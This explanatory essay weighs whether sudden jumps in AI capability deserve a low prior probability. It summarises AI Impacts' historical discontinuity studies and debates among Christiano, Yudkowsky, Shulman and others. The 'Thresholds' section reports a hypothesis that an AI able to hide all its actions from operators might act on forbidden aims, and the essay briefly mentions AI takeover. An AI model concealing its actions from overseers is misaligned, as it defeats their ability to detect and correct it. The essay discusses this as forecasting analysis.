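# Should sudden jumps in AI capability be given a low prior probability?

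## What counts as a sudden jump, and what a prior probability is

Forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will improve gradually or jump suddenly. Some expect progress to stay gradual up to and past superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. On this gradualist view, anyone who predicts a decisive sudden jump should give a specific reason for it, because such jumps are uncommon in the history of technology. Holders of the discontinuity view answer that good reasons exist, or at least that a jump should not be assumed unlikely from the start. Others are less concerned with this question because they think the safety lessons researchers learn on weaker systems could fail on stronger ones even if progress is perfectly smooth.

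Whether AI capability is likely to jump suddenly matters for planning. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, discusses jumps on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group says it thinks such a jump would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and would make very sudden surprises more likely. The essay *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* lists practical questions that depend on whether jumps occur, including whether people will know when dangerous abilities are close and whether they can respond in time. No official forecast settles the matter. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to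 2030 slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates dramatically.

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing working software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of ability on other tasks.

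### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a jump, which it calls a "discontinuity", as a single advance that pushes a measure of progress well above the level expected from its past trend. It measures the size of the jump as the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same improvement.

Its example is computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and rates them on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into a number. The best rating rose steadily for decades, except in 2007, when by AI Impacts' reading it jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress. *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), a later study by the group, reports a four-year jump in 2008, presumably the same event. The association seems to have introduced faster computers just as a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took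 the lead, and AI Impacts attributes the jump partly to each. So even when progress is very regular, the size and date of a jump depend slightly on the choice of data and trend line, and the jump may not come from a single invention.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of how to calculate the size of a jump. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now takes it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a jump.

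*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts' study of past technologies, uses this method and classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. The chess jump is under 10 years, so it is neither. The study also labels a jump "robust" if a researcher judges it to be a clear departure from an established trend. When the earlier record is short or noisy, almost any new point would miss the trend line somewhat, so a miss is weak evidence.

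Describing the past trend also takes judgement. The researchers normally assume either linear growth (the same amount each year) or exponential growth (the same percentage each year), and the choice of curve can greatly change the size of a jump. AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern*, an outsized steamship of 1858, was around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth keeps rising.

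AI Impacts excludes measures that merely go from zero to something. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world rose from zero to one on the first day a factory made them, which is infinitely many years of progress by this arithmetic but is uninteresting. AI Impacts also excludes contrived measures and ones that nobody is trying to improve, and gives the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns as an example.

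Excluding zero-to-something cases is harder to justify for AI than for scooters. If every earlier system scored zero on some benchmark, there is no past rate to compare with, and someone who expects discontinuities could object that the definition rules out exactly the case that worries them. AI Impacts replies that a new ability that mattered a great deal would also cause a visible jump in some broader measure with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This seems right for most technologies, though the group concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

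*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes a reply from Katja Grace, a primary author of the AI Impacts investigation, who says that by a sudden jump she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. A sudden improvement while a single system is being trained interests her only if the finished system ends up far ahead of its predecessor.

### Jumps, trend breaks, speed and dates

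People often argue about "discontinuity" while meaning different things by it. *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* distinguishes between a break in the curve of progress, the steepness of the curve, and calendar time. It also helps to distinguish a one-time jump, after which progress resumes its old pace, from a permanent change of pace.

Suppose the best AI system scored 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years on a test with no maximum score. To illustrate the differences, the table shows three ways the scores could continue.

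| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but continuous | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Trend break | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |

**Fast but continuous progress.** The score doubles every year. It gains 64 points in Year 8, more than in all the earlier years together, but extrapolating from the first four years would have predicted every later score exactly. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* uses "continuous" in this sense, to mean development roughly in line with extrapolation from the past, which need not be slow. ("Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.) The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely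 higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is very steep. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years.

This picture used to be called "slow takeoff", a label that has caused a good deal of confusion. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the term. Replacements suggested there include "smooth" versus "sharp" and "long" versus "short", but these two pairs don't mean the same thing.

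In the jump case, the score goes from 8 to 128 in Year 5, which is four doublings in one year, and then returns to doubling annually. Four years of progress happened in one, so the jump is three years, below AI Impacts' lower threshold of ten. To reach ten years, the Year 5 system would have had to score 16,384. A jump of a given number of years therefore requires a much larger improvement on a fast trend than on a slow one, which matters when a measure developed for ships and bridges is applied to software.

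In the series with a **trend break**, the score quadruples each year from Year 5 instead of doubling. The first point after the break is only one year ahead of the old trend, but the gap widens, and by Year 8 this series has overtaken the one with the jump. Land speed records are a real example. According to AI Impacts, their annual gains rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history.

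Jumps and trend breaks tend to happen together. Grace (2020) counted 15 trends with a relatively sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the warmest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) both jumped and changed pace in the late 1980s.

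A jump and a trend break can also be hard to tell apart when data is sparse. In the table, the series with the jump and the series with the trend break are both at 512 in Year 7. An observer with measurements only for Years 4 and 7 would compute a three-year jump for either one and could not tell whether the extra progress had ended or would continue. AI Impacts' convention is to keep the expected rate after one surprising point and start a new trend after two in a row.

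**Early arrival.** The rows don't show when AI reaches a level that matters, because that depends on where the level is. If the dangerous score is 16, the steady series reaches it in Year 5 without a surprise of any kind. If the dangerous score is about a million, the steady series reaches it in Year 21 and the series with the jump reaches it in Year 18. So someone can expect superintelligence soon with no jump on the way, or expect a jump and still expect a long wait.

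Whether institutions have time to react depends heavily on how quickly AI improves in calendar time. Jumps matter more for whether one company can pull far ahead of the rest, although *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* points out that a few months of secrecy might be enough to create such a lead if progress is continuous and very fast.

### Prior probability and evidence

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability someone gives to a claim before weighing the evidence specific to the case. A natural way to set a prior is to use a base rate, which is how often the event has happened among comparable past cases. The set of cases that count as comparable is called the reference class.

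AI Impacts follows this pattern. It uses how often past technologies jumped as a baseline, then adjusts the estimate up or down using evidence particular to AI. The baseline is rough because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, rather than trying to sample from a well-defined class. By their own account, the frequency they found is at best a loose upper bound for similar trends.

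Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class. AI could be grouped with all technologies, with software, or with the few inventions that rest on a newly discovered physical effect, and probability theory does not determine which is right. A base rate is also usable only if it comes with a time period, because a 2% chance of a jump in any one year comes to about 18% over ten years if the years are independent.

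Evidence changes a prior probability through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose an early sign would appear in 60% of cases where a jump is coming and 30% where none is. The likelihood ratio is then 2 in favour of a jump. Even a dramatic sign has a ratio of 1 if it would appear in 90% of cases either way, so seeing it should not change the probability of a jump.

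The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. A prior of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1:19. Multiplying the first number by a likelihood ratio of 2 gives 2:19, which is a probability of 2/(2 + 19), or about 9.5%.

One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2. When pieces of evidence are independent, their bits add and their ratios multiply, so two bits are a ratio of 4 and three are a ratio of 8. Two essays that rest on the same analogy are not independent, so they don't count as two bits. Starting from 5%, two bits raise the probability to about 17%, and it takes a little over four to reach an even chance. Starting from 1%, it takes between six and seven bits to reach an even chance.

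If the prior is 5%, a few moderately good arguments are enough to make a jump a serious possibility, so calling the prior "low" is a modest claim about where to begin. One bit of evidence raises a 5% prior to 9.5% and a 30% prior to 46%, so two people can agree completely about the new evidence and still reach very different probabilities.

### Which jump, how large, by when

The claim "AI progress will be discontinuous" is too vague to be given a prior probability. We first have to specify which measure jumps, by how much, and before what date.

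Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the gradualist side, has offered a formulation that comes close. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that world output will complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The prediction has a specific measure, a size, and an order of events instead of a date, so in principle anyone could check it afterwards. But it concerns how sharply economic growth accelerates. A jump in AI capability might take years to show up in output, and growth might accelerate abruptly because of a trend break that involved no jump.

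The probability of a sudden jump probably depends most on which measure is used. There are thousands of benchmarks, and the chance that at least one of them jumps in a given year is far higher than the chance for any particular one, let alone for something as broad as the share of paid work that AI can do. A usable question would be whether, before the end of 2035, a single new AI system will put a named measure at least ten years ahead of its previous trend. The measure would need an established record, and people would need to have been trying to improve it already. For the dispute about superintelligence, it would also have to be a measure on which a ten-year lead would be decisive.

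## The case for a low prior

The economist Robin Hanson defended a gradualist view in 2008, in a blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. By Astral Codex Ten's account, Hanson expected AI to change the world in roughly the way farming and industry had. He expected many people to invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention leading to others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

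Two written versions of the case appeared on the same day, 24 February 2018. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AGI was more likely to look like a continuous acceleration spread across a large firm or the whole economy than like a breakthrough within a small group. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced AI Impacts' collection of reasons to expect a jump and found none of them very compelling. But she suspected that she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the question disagreed. She also found the debate disappointing because it had changed few minds, and much of the evidence seemed to exist only in personal conversations.

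AI Impacts starts from the base rate of jumps across all technologies, which it considers extremely low, and then looks for ways in which AGI differs from other technologies that would raise the estimate. The group reviewed eleven proposed reasons and found none of them convincing, though it still calls the question open. Christiano adds an explanation of why progress tends to be gradual in the first place. Put together, the argument is:

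1. Large jumps are rare on measures that people care about and are trying to improve.
2. Before anyone builds a very powerful system, someone usually builds a slightly worse one that does nearly as much.
3. In crowded, well-funded fields, people find the large and easy gains early.
4. So a decisive jump in AI is unlikely unless something specific to AI makes one likely.

### Why jumps are rare on measures people care about

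When AI Impacts wrote its page, its investigation was unfinished. It had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years and knew of several other likely ones. The restriction to measures people care about is important because narrow measures jump easily. When Apple releases a new version of its operating system, the number of people using that version presumably shoots up that day, but the number using any operating system does not. AI Impacts similarly expects miles of transport per dollar to change more smoothly than miles of scooter travel per dollar, and those to change more smoothly than miles per dollar on one brand of scooter. A new product mostly takes over work from older products, so the broad measure barely moves.

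Christiano also points out that features of a technology often change rapidly when nobody is trying to improve them. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more steadily than incidental properties.

In a 2021 written exchange among AI safety researchers, Carl Shulman, who shares much of Christiano's view, argued that when thousands or millions of people contribute to a technology, their contributions average out, because the ideas found so far are not concentrated in a few enormous ones. For example, suppose a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent contributions, and the standard deviation of each contribution (a measure of how much it varies) equals its average size. The standard deviation of the year's progress is then 1/√*n* of its average, which is 50% for four contributions and 1% for 10,000.

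The calculation fails if one idea is occasionally worth more than thousands of others combined, because adding contributors then does little to smooth the total. So the averaging argument needs evidence that ideas aren't that unequal. Shulman's evidence is the record of past technologies, including computer science, which supports the argument only to the extent that the ideas still to be found resemble the ones already found.

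### Why a slightly worse system usually comes first

Christiano argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI, because it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself. He adds that an AI slightly short of incredible intelligence would still transform the world, and would bring almost as much economic growth and military strength as an incredibly intelligent one. The argument needs this second claim because if the weaker system achieved very little, its successor could still take everyone by surprise.

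AI Impacts questions whether copying would cause a jump, even though a developer with one AGI could run copies on a huge number of computers and the world's total supply of intelligence might seem to leap overnight. All software is easy to copy. A better audio player, for example, could go onto millions of machines, but on each of them it would replace one that was only slightly worse. People also have little reason to hurry to switch, since the player they have works.

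AI Impacts accepts that if human-level AGI had appeared when the group was writing, it might have spread fast enough to cause a jump, because there would have been no nearly equal system for it to replace. But the program would already have been a jump by other measures before anyone copied it, so it is hard to see how copying could start a jump, though it can make one larger.

Christiano makes a similar point about money. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum for an AI that could only transform the world, since the investors would have had six months of enormous profits. In 2021 he applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then a system built years earlier could have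 done it in a month and would have reached superintelligence first.

Yudkowsky replied that a system can contain most of a later system's technology and have almost none of its effect. He argued that a year before Bitcoin, nobody launched a cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He also objected that "before" doesn't specify how long before. A mediocre self-improving AI might precede an excellent one by five years or five days, and the gradualist conclusion follows only if the interval is long.

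These objections seem right about the general principle. One can nearly always find a predecessor of some kind, so its existence is weak evidence that progress was gradual in any useful sense. For progress to count as gradual, the predecessor has to do most of the same job and arrive early enough for people to use it. Audio players satisfy both conditions. Whether AGI would satisfy them depends on whether the abilities that matter most come in degrees, which we can't learn from the history of audio players.

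### Why crowded fields find the big gains early

In Christiano's view, two things make it harder for a small group to leap ahead. Making anything valuable usually takes a great deal of work, and more people work on a problem when the rewards for solving it are larger. He regards the first as a strong empirical fact about technology and the second as a slightly weaker one about society.

Ajeya Cotra, another participant in the 2021 exchange, explained how Christiano's view accounts for the first aeroplane, an apparent counterexample because nobody had flown one before the Wright brothers. Their aeroplane was a crude prototype, and aircraft changed the travel industry only after decades of further investment. Almost nobody had been trying to make machines fly higher, whereas many people were trying to reduce the cost of travelling a mile, which the first flight did not suddenly lower. On this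 view, AI has already had its first flight, perhaps with the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet, and the systems that transform the world will come from the large industry that has grown up since.

Christiano treats AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, in much the same way. He thought it jumped ahead because a large laboratory had taken over a problem on which individual programmers had set the standard, and he estimated the jump at a few years of progress. A laboratory can't repeat this in a field where its rivals already spend as much as they can. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected the figure to reach trillions before AI became powerful enough to be decisive. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's position if spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

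The same reasoning applies to specific sources of sudden improvement. Some people expect a jump because more computing hardware might make AI disproportionately better. AI Impacts replies that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it as they neared AGI. Christiano makes a similar argument about universality, by which he means a system's ability to keep learning until it can do anything. If universality is very helpful, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it, so it should first appear in systems that are otherwise weak.

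AI Impacts extends the argument to thresholds, using an imaginary gun. Suppose existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. If they succeeded, bullet speed might jump, but the value buyers got for their money would not jump much, because the better gun would also cost far more.

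The group says this is a theoretical argument and that it doesn't know how well supported it is. Its one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. This is not very reassuring, because a country threatened with the first atomic bomb would care far more about its explosive power than its cost-effectiveness. A jump in raw capability may be enough to give one party a decisive advantage over the others.

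Competitors also can't exploit an opportunity that nobody knows about. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, compared AI research to a market and noted that even a perfectly efficient market can't account for a fact of physics that nobody has discovered. Yudkowsky also doubted that money makes research progress smoothly, because core research teams often gain little from adding people beyond about fifty. The argument from crowded fields is therefore strongest for improvements that anyone could buy with more hardware or more engineers, and much weaker for a single missing insight.

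### When a low base rate shifts the burden of proof

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defended the gradualist side in 2021, gave an example in which the burden of proof clearly shifts. Suppose a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice, a real person in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. If we know nothing else about her, a probability below 10% is reasonable because most people don't have hidden skeletons. The probability should rise a little if we learn that Alice loves Halloween, and a lot if we learn that she runs a haunted house every year. Shah thought the same reasoning applied to AI. He would start with a probability of around 5% for a sudden jump, and he had not yet seen a detail about AI that called for a large change.

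A low base rate of jumps across technologies puts the burden on those who expect one in AI to identify a feature that most other technologies lack. AI Impacts finds that many of the proposed reasons fail this test. All software is easy to copy, positive feedback loops are common everywhere, and society has invented many simple things before. If technologies with these features rarely jumped, the base rate already accounts for the features, and they give no further reason to expect a jump in AI.

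Several weak reasons could still add up to a strong one. AI Impacts lists eleven reasons to expect a jump, but treats three of them as variants of others on the list, or as close enough to combine. If the remaining eight were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of just 1.2 in favour of a jump, together they would raise a prior of 5% to about 18%. Treating all eleven as independent would raise it to about 28%.

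Christiano rejects this possibility, saying that each of the factors people cite is perfectly consistent with continuous change, so none of them undermines it. But an observation can be consistent with continuous change and still be somewhat more probable if a jump is coming, which would make it some evidence for a jump. To dismiss the whole list, a gradualist has to argue that each factor is about equally probable whether or not a jump is coming.

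Yudkowsky objected to treating a slow takeoff as the default. He asked readers to imagine a mirror-image essay that starts from a fast takeoff and shows that each argument for a slow one might fail. Such an essay would be just as easy to write. Finding holes in the other side's arguments only leaves the default in place, so the conclusion depends on whether the default has independent support.

In the gradualists' case the support is the base rate, and the base rate depends on the reference class. Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyone agrees that 2% of ordinary technologies jump by a decisive amount and that 40% of those based on a newly discovered physical effect do. The remaining question is which group AI belongs to:

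| Probability that AI belongs with ordinary technologies | Prior probability of a jump |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3.9% |
| 70% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 21% |

The people in these three rows agree completely about history. When the person in the top row tells the person in the bottom row that a jump needs a special reason, the first person is in effect repeating that AI is an ordinary technology. This shifts the burden of proof only if both of them already accept that classification, or if one of them can defend it with evidence about AI.

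### Bensinger's objection

Bensinger doubted that past industries were relevant at all. There may or may not be an algorithm, quite different from current approaches, that could reason about science as well as a human without needing a huge amount of computing power. We have no reason to expect bridge lengths or ship sizes to differ between a universe where such an algorithm exists and one where it doesn't. The history of bridges is equally probable in both universes, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether the algorithm exists.

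Bensinger compared using a base rate for all technologies to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have the book you want because most shops don't sell books. Once you know what kind of shop you are in, the figure for shops in general is useless. He thinks the relevant fact about AGI is that it would be able to do what human intelligence does, and human intelligence has already taken over the world once.

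Cotra replied that bridges and AI are comparable because people try hard to improve both, and that nobody was claiming they are alike in structure. The historical evidence is about how often such effort produces an innovation that far outdoes everything before it. Richard Ngo, another participant, agreed with Bensinger that facts about physics and intelligence aren't closely related. But he thought history could still show how rare great leaps of insight are, and whether people tend to exaggerate the difference between new technologies and old ones.

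Shah argued more generally that if new discoveries in many fields rarely have an immediate large effect, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it, and without further information we should expect that reason to apply to AI too. Bensinger accepted that this was a valid form of argument but doubted that it carried much weight. Shah agreed that a bomb based on entirely new physics would be a good reason to move away from the base rate, but he saw no sign that AGI would differ from existing AI in the way that a nuclear bomb differs from gunpowder.

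Bensinger seems right that bridges provide no evidence about whether a vastly better algorithm exists. But a jump in AI also requires people to find that algorithm before they find and use anything nearly as good. Past industries provide some evidence about this, because it depends on how people search for improvements. So the historical base rate should count for something, but for less than it would for a new kind of ship. How much less depends largely on whether AGI will be a scaled-up version of existing systems, which has to be judged from evidence about AI.

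### What the gradualist view does not claim

Someone can give a jump a low prior and still expect AI to be extremely disruptive soon. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, and he warned in 2018 that even a "slow" takeoff would last only a few years, during which people could easily fail to respond well. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about what happens beforehand. He expects that before anyone builds superintelligence, weaker systems will have transformed the world, and general AI systems will be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year.

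Christiano sometimes says that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky complained that "sooner" is misleading because it is relative to the arrival of superintelligence, not to the present. Someone who expects a long build-up might also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so they might expect the large effects to begin at a later date than someone who expects a sudden jump would.

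Gradualists also disagree about speed. Hanson was thinking of decades or centuries. Davidson's climb to full automation takes about three years, and according to Astral Codex Ten he expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Davidson's transition would be over within one or two election cycles, leaving governments far less time to plan than Hanson's would.

The view also doesn't rule out a takeover by a small group or by AI systems themselves. Grace thinks this could happen without a sudden jump in anything, although she considers it less likely. Christiano would expect a very abrupt takeoff if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capability, and then one day started doing so. Several years of delayed acceleration could then happen at once.

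The view also doesn't require a tiny probability. In a later discussion, Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, in which his prediction about the doubling of world output would fail, and 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind of scenario that Yudkowsky imagines. Bensinger had said he could understand someone giving Yudkowsky's picture 25%, but he was puzzled by the idea that the efficiency of AI research alone could push the figure down to about 5%.

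## The case for expecting a jump

Yudkowsky rejects gradual progress as the default and gives specific reasons why AI might jump. In the 2021 exchange, he said that important technologies often begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field, where few people are investing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane cost almost nothing compared with total spending on better ways to travel. Similarly, the world could be spending a trillion dollars on AI while the decisive system came from a part of the field that had received one billion.

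Christiano asked for an example, other than nuclear weapons, of a technology that had the kind of sudden effect Yudkowsky expected from AI. Yudkowsky again offered the Wright brothers, whose first aeroplane Christiano saw as a crude prototype that mattered only after much more investment. But Yudkowsky also said he expected AGI to be unlike earlier technologies, so his case depends mostly on the reasons specific to intelligence.

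### From apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and a fairly recent common ancestor, but only humans build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky treats this as important evidence about how intelligence works. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he used human evolution to set a lower bound on how much extra investment in a mind can increase its ability.

Yudkowsky concludes from human evolution that a small change to the design of a mind can add ability in many areas at once. Natural selection changes brains by adding a few genes at a time. It favoured early humans who were good at tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, but the brains it produced were also capable of refining uranium, which none of those humans needed to do. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of humans' effect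 on the world. If AI researchers come across a similar change, they might see little sign of the jump in the system before it.

The usual reply is that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at. Christiano argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless at engineering because evolution wasn't selecting them for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be pushing for it all the time. AI Impacts adds that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and it isn't clear that humans outdid earlier hominids at this by an unusual margin. If evolution had selected for the things humans are good at, it could probably have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat worse. AI Impacts also suspects that humans may owe their success more to language and shared inventions than to individual intelligence.

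Yudkowsky answered that even if evolution was selecting for something different, this doesn't show that AI developers will find the intermediate stages it skipped. In his view, gradual progress requires a kind of AI that is general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to go much further, and developers have to find it years before they find anything better. He thought Christiano was assuming this without describing such a system.

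Christiano also argued that the example could provide only limited evidence for a jump. Let *p* be the probability that, even if intelligence improves gradually under deliberate effort, evolution would produce a leap like the one from apes to humans because it wasn't selecting for usefulness. The leap has a probability of at least *p* on the gradualist view and at most 1 on the rival view, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a jump is at most 1/*p*. The example can therefore raise a 5% prior to at most 9.5% if *p* is 50%, or about 34% if *p* is 10%. Yudkowsky doubted that *p* was high, because theories that explain away the few contrary cases often have low priors.

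A related dispute is whether humans differ from apes mainly in brain size. When Cotra asked Yudkowsky what would change if they did, he said it would be a very different world, one in which more of the same brain tissue predictably produced more of the same ability. Christiano guessed that size was the main difference. Yudkowsky objected that if size were enough, some huge animal should have become intelligent long ago, since elephants have larger brains than humans and large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than hominids could.

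Shulman found that an elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which handles much of fine motor control and seems to control the trunk. In the cerebral cortex, humans have about three times as many neurons as elephants, in half the mass. Primates also pack in neurons more efficiently than rodents as their brains grow, which is more like better hardware than better software. Shulman leaned towards explaining human intelligence by the size of the brain, how much it learns and what motivates it, though he said the evidence didn't settle the matter.

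Yudkowsky thought the last common ancestor of apes and humans should already have had about 95% of what mattered, and he wasn't insisting on a major new algorithm after that point. He was more confident that hominids had better algorithms than dinosaurs. Cotra asked why, in that case, the equivalent step in AI should still lie ahead. It could have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's connections as it learns. This question is difficult for the argument because, if the step is already in the past, the remaining progress is mostly a matter of scaling up.

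Of the proposed reasons, this one comes closest to what gradualists ask for, because it concerns intelligence itself rather than a feature AI shares with other software. AI Impacts considers it currently weak but says further research could make it compelling. The research would have to show that individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, and that evolution was plausibly selecting for those tasks, perhaps indirectly. It would also have to show that individual ability, rather than the sharing of inventions, explains most of humanity's success. The group would also like to know how closely brain size tracks particular skills.

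### A simple core still to be found

Yudkowsky suspects that general intelligence has a core, a fairly compact set of methods that would let a system reason well about almost anything. In 2021 he thought that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned a vast number of shallow patterns without acquiring this core, and that making them bigger would not be enough. Christiano didn't think a core was missing, and he expected later models to seem to understand what was going on and to improve smoothly up to human level.

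AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple. Evolution found it relatively quickly, and a large class of intellectual work might require little beyond the mental moves needed for Go. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might already be the simple method, in which case developers mainly need more hardware. The group replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. It would change its mind if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps that its historical search had missed.

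A simple idea won't necessarily produce a jump, because it can work badly at first. In an online discussion, Christiano said that methods with more potential usually start out worse than the ones they replace and overtake them later, as cars did with horses. A critic answered that people invest little in the new method while it is bad, which leaves more room for rapid improvement once they switch. The poor quality of early cars would therefore not have been a good reason for investors in the horse economy to feel safe.

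Algorithms are a closer comparison than cars. Another participant pointed out that better algorithms can be enormously faster. Sorting a million items takes on the order of a trillion steps with a crude method and about 20 million with merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. But historically, the efficient methods did not come long after the crude ones. John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945, at about the time Konrad Zuse wrote down a crude method, and the 1890 United States census had already used another efficient method, using both machines and clerks. The participant largely withdrew the claim that performance often jumps, except when a problem is new and people quickly find a fairly good algorithm. That exception matters if general intelligence turns out to be such a problem. Christiano guessed that big jumps account for around 10% of progress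 on algorithmic problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Christiano also tried to find out what Yudkowsky would count as a major innovation in AI. He proposed several changes to the design of language models, and Yudkowsky rated each as large or small. By those ratings, Christiano said, researchers were already making large changes more than once a year. Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to find a big change to try but much harder to find one that works, and that big changes more often bring small improvements.

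The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, is a useful test because Yudkowsky regarded it as a real innovation. Christiano estimated that the older design it replaced would lag by a factor of about three if researchers kept refining it. Shulman cited a measurement that the computing needed for a fixed task halved about every 16 months. If Christiano's factor refers to computing, the transformer was worth roughly two years of progress at that rate. Yudkowsky doubted Christiano's estimate but admitted he wouldn't have predicted the transformer's importance from a description of it.

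His colleague Nate Soares described the expected jump as one that doesn't require a break in any system's learning curve. In his account, developers build systems in different ways, and some new system improves much faster than its predecessors as soon as it starts working. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and similar games, learned without massive leaps during training. Its developers had rebuilt AlphaGo's design, and the new system learned faster.

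A core that developers haven't yet found would be an independent reason to expect a jump. But much of the evidence for such a core comes from human evolution, so counting the comparison between humans and apes once for the evolutionary argument and again for this one would be a mistake.

### Thresholds

Steady gains on one measure can produce a sudden gain on another. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve gradually until one can reach the next island. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. The reaction dies out if 1,000 neutrons produce 999 successors on average, but grows if they produce 1,001. If nothing intervened, a million neutrons would become about 45 after 10,000 generations in the first case and about 22 billion in the second. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold.

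Another of his thresholds concerns concealment. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing forbidden, since it would probably get caught, but one that can hide everything might act. So even if the ability to conceal things grew smoothly, the operators may never see an attempt 95% as serious as the real one.

He also expected institutions to block the effects of moderately capable AI. A car that handles 99% of road situations has almost no economic value, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little when approval takes most of the time. AI could then become much more capable without changing the economy until it was able to bypass institutions.

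Shulman thought this greatly exaggerated the obstacles. He went through the American economy sector by sector and found trillions of dollars of activity that regulation doesn't heavily restrict, including manufacturing, warehouses and the internal work of software companies. He added that historical growth figures already include a normal amount of stupidity. Yudkowsky compared the list to a recipe that has cheerful ingredients but leaves out how much disaster to add. Shulman's reply seems stronger, because moderately capable AI could have a large effect even if only some of these sectors were open to it.

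AI Impacts expects the cost of crossing a threshold to rise with the reward, as in its example of the imaginary gun. It says that even if sudden gains in value were common, someone would still have to explain why AGI is especially prone to them. One proposed explanation is that AI will compete with people, so going from slightly worse than a human to slightly better could release a lot of value at once, and technologies rarely overtake anything as widespread as human labour. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage varies by task, so AI would pass many small thresholds at different times. It would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some important mental ability.

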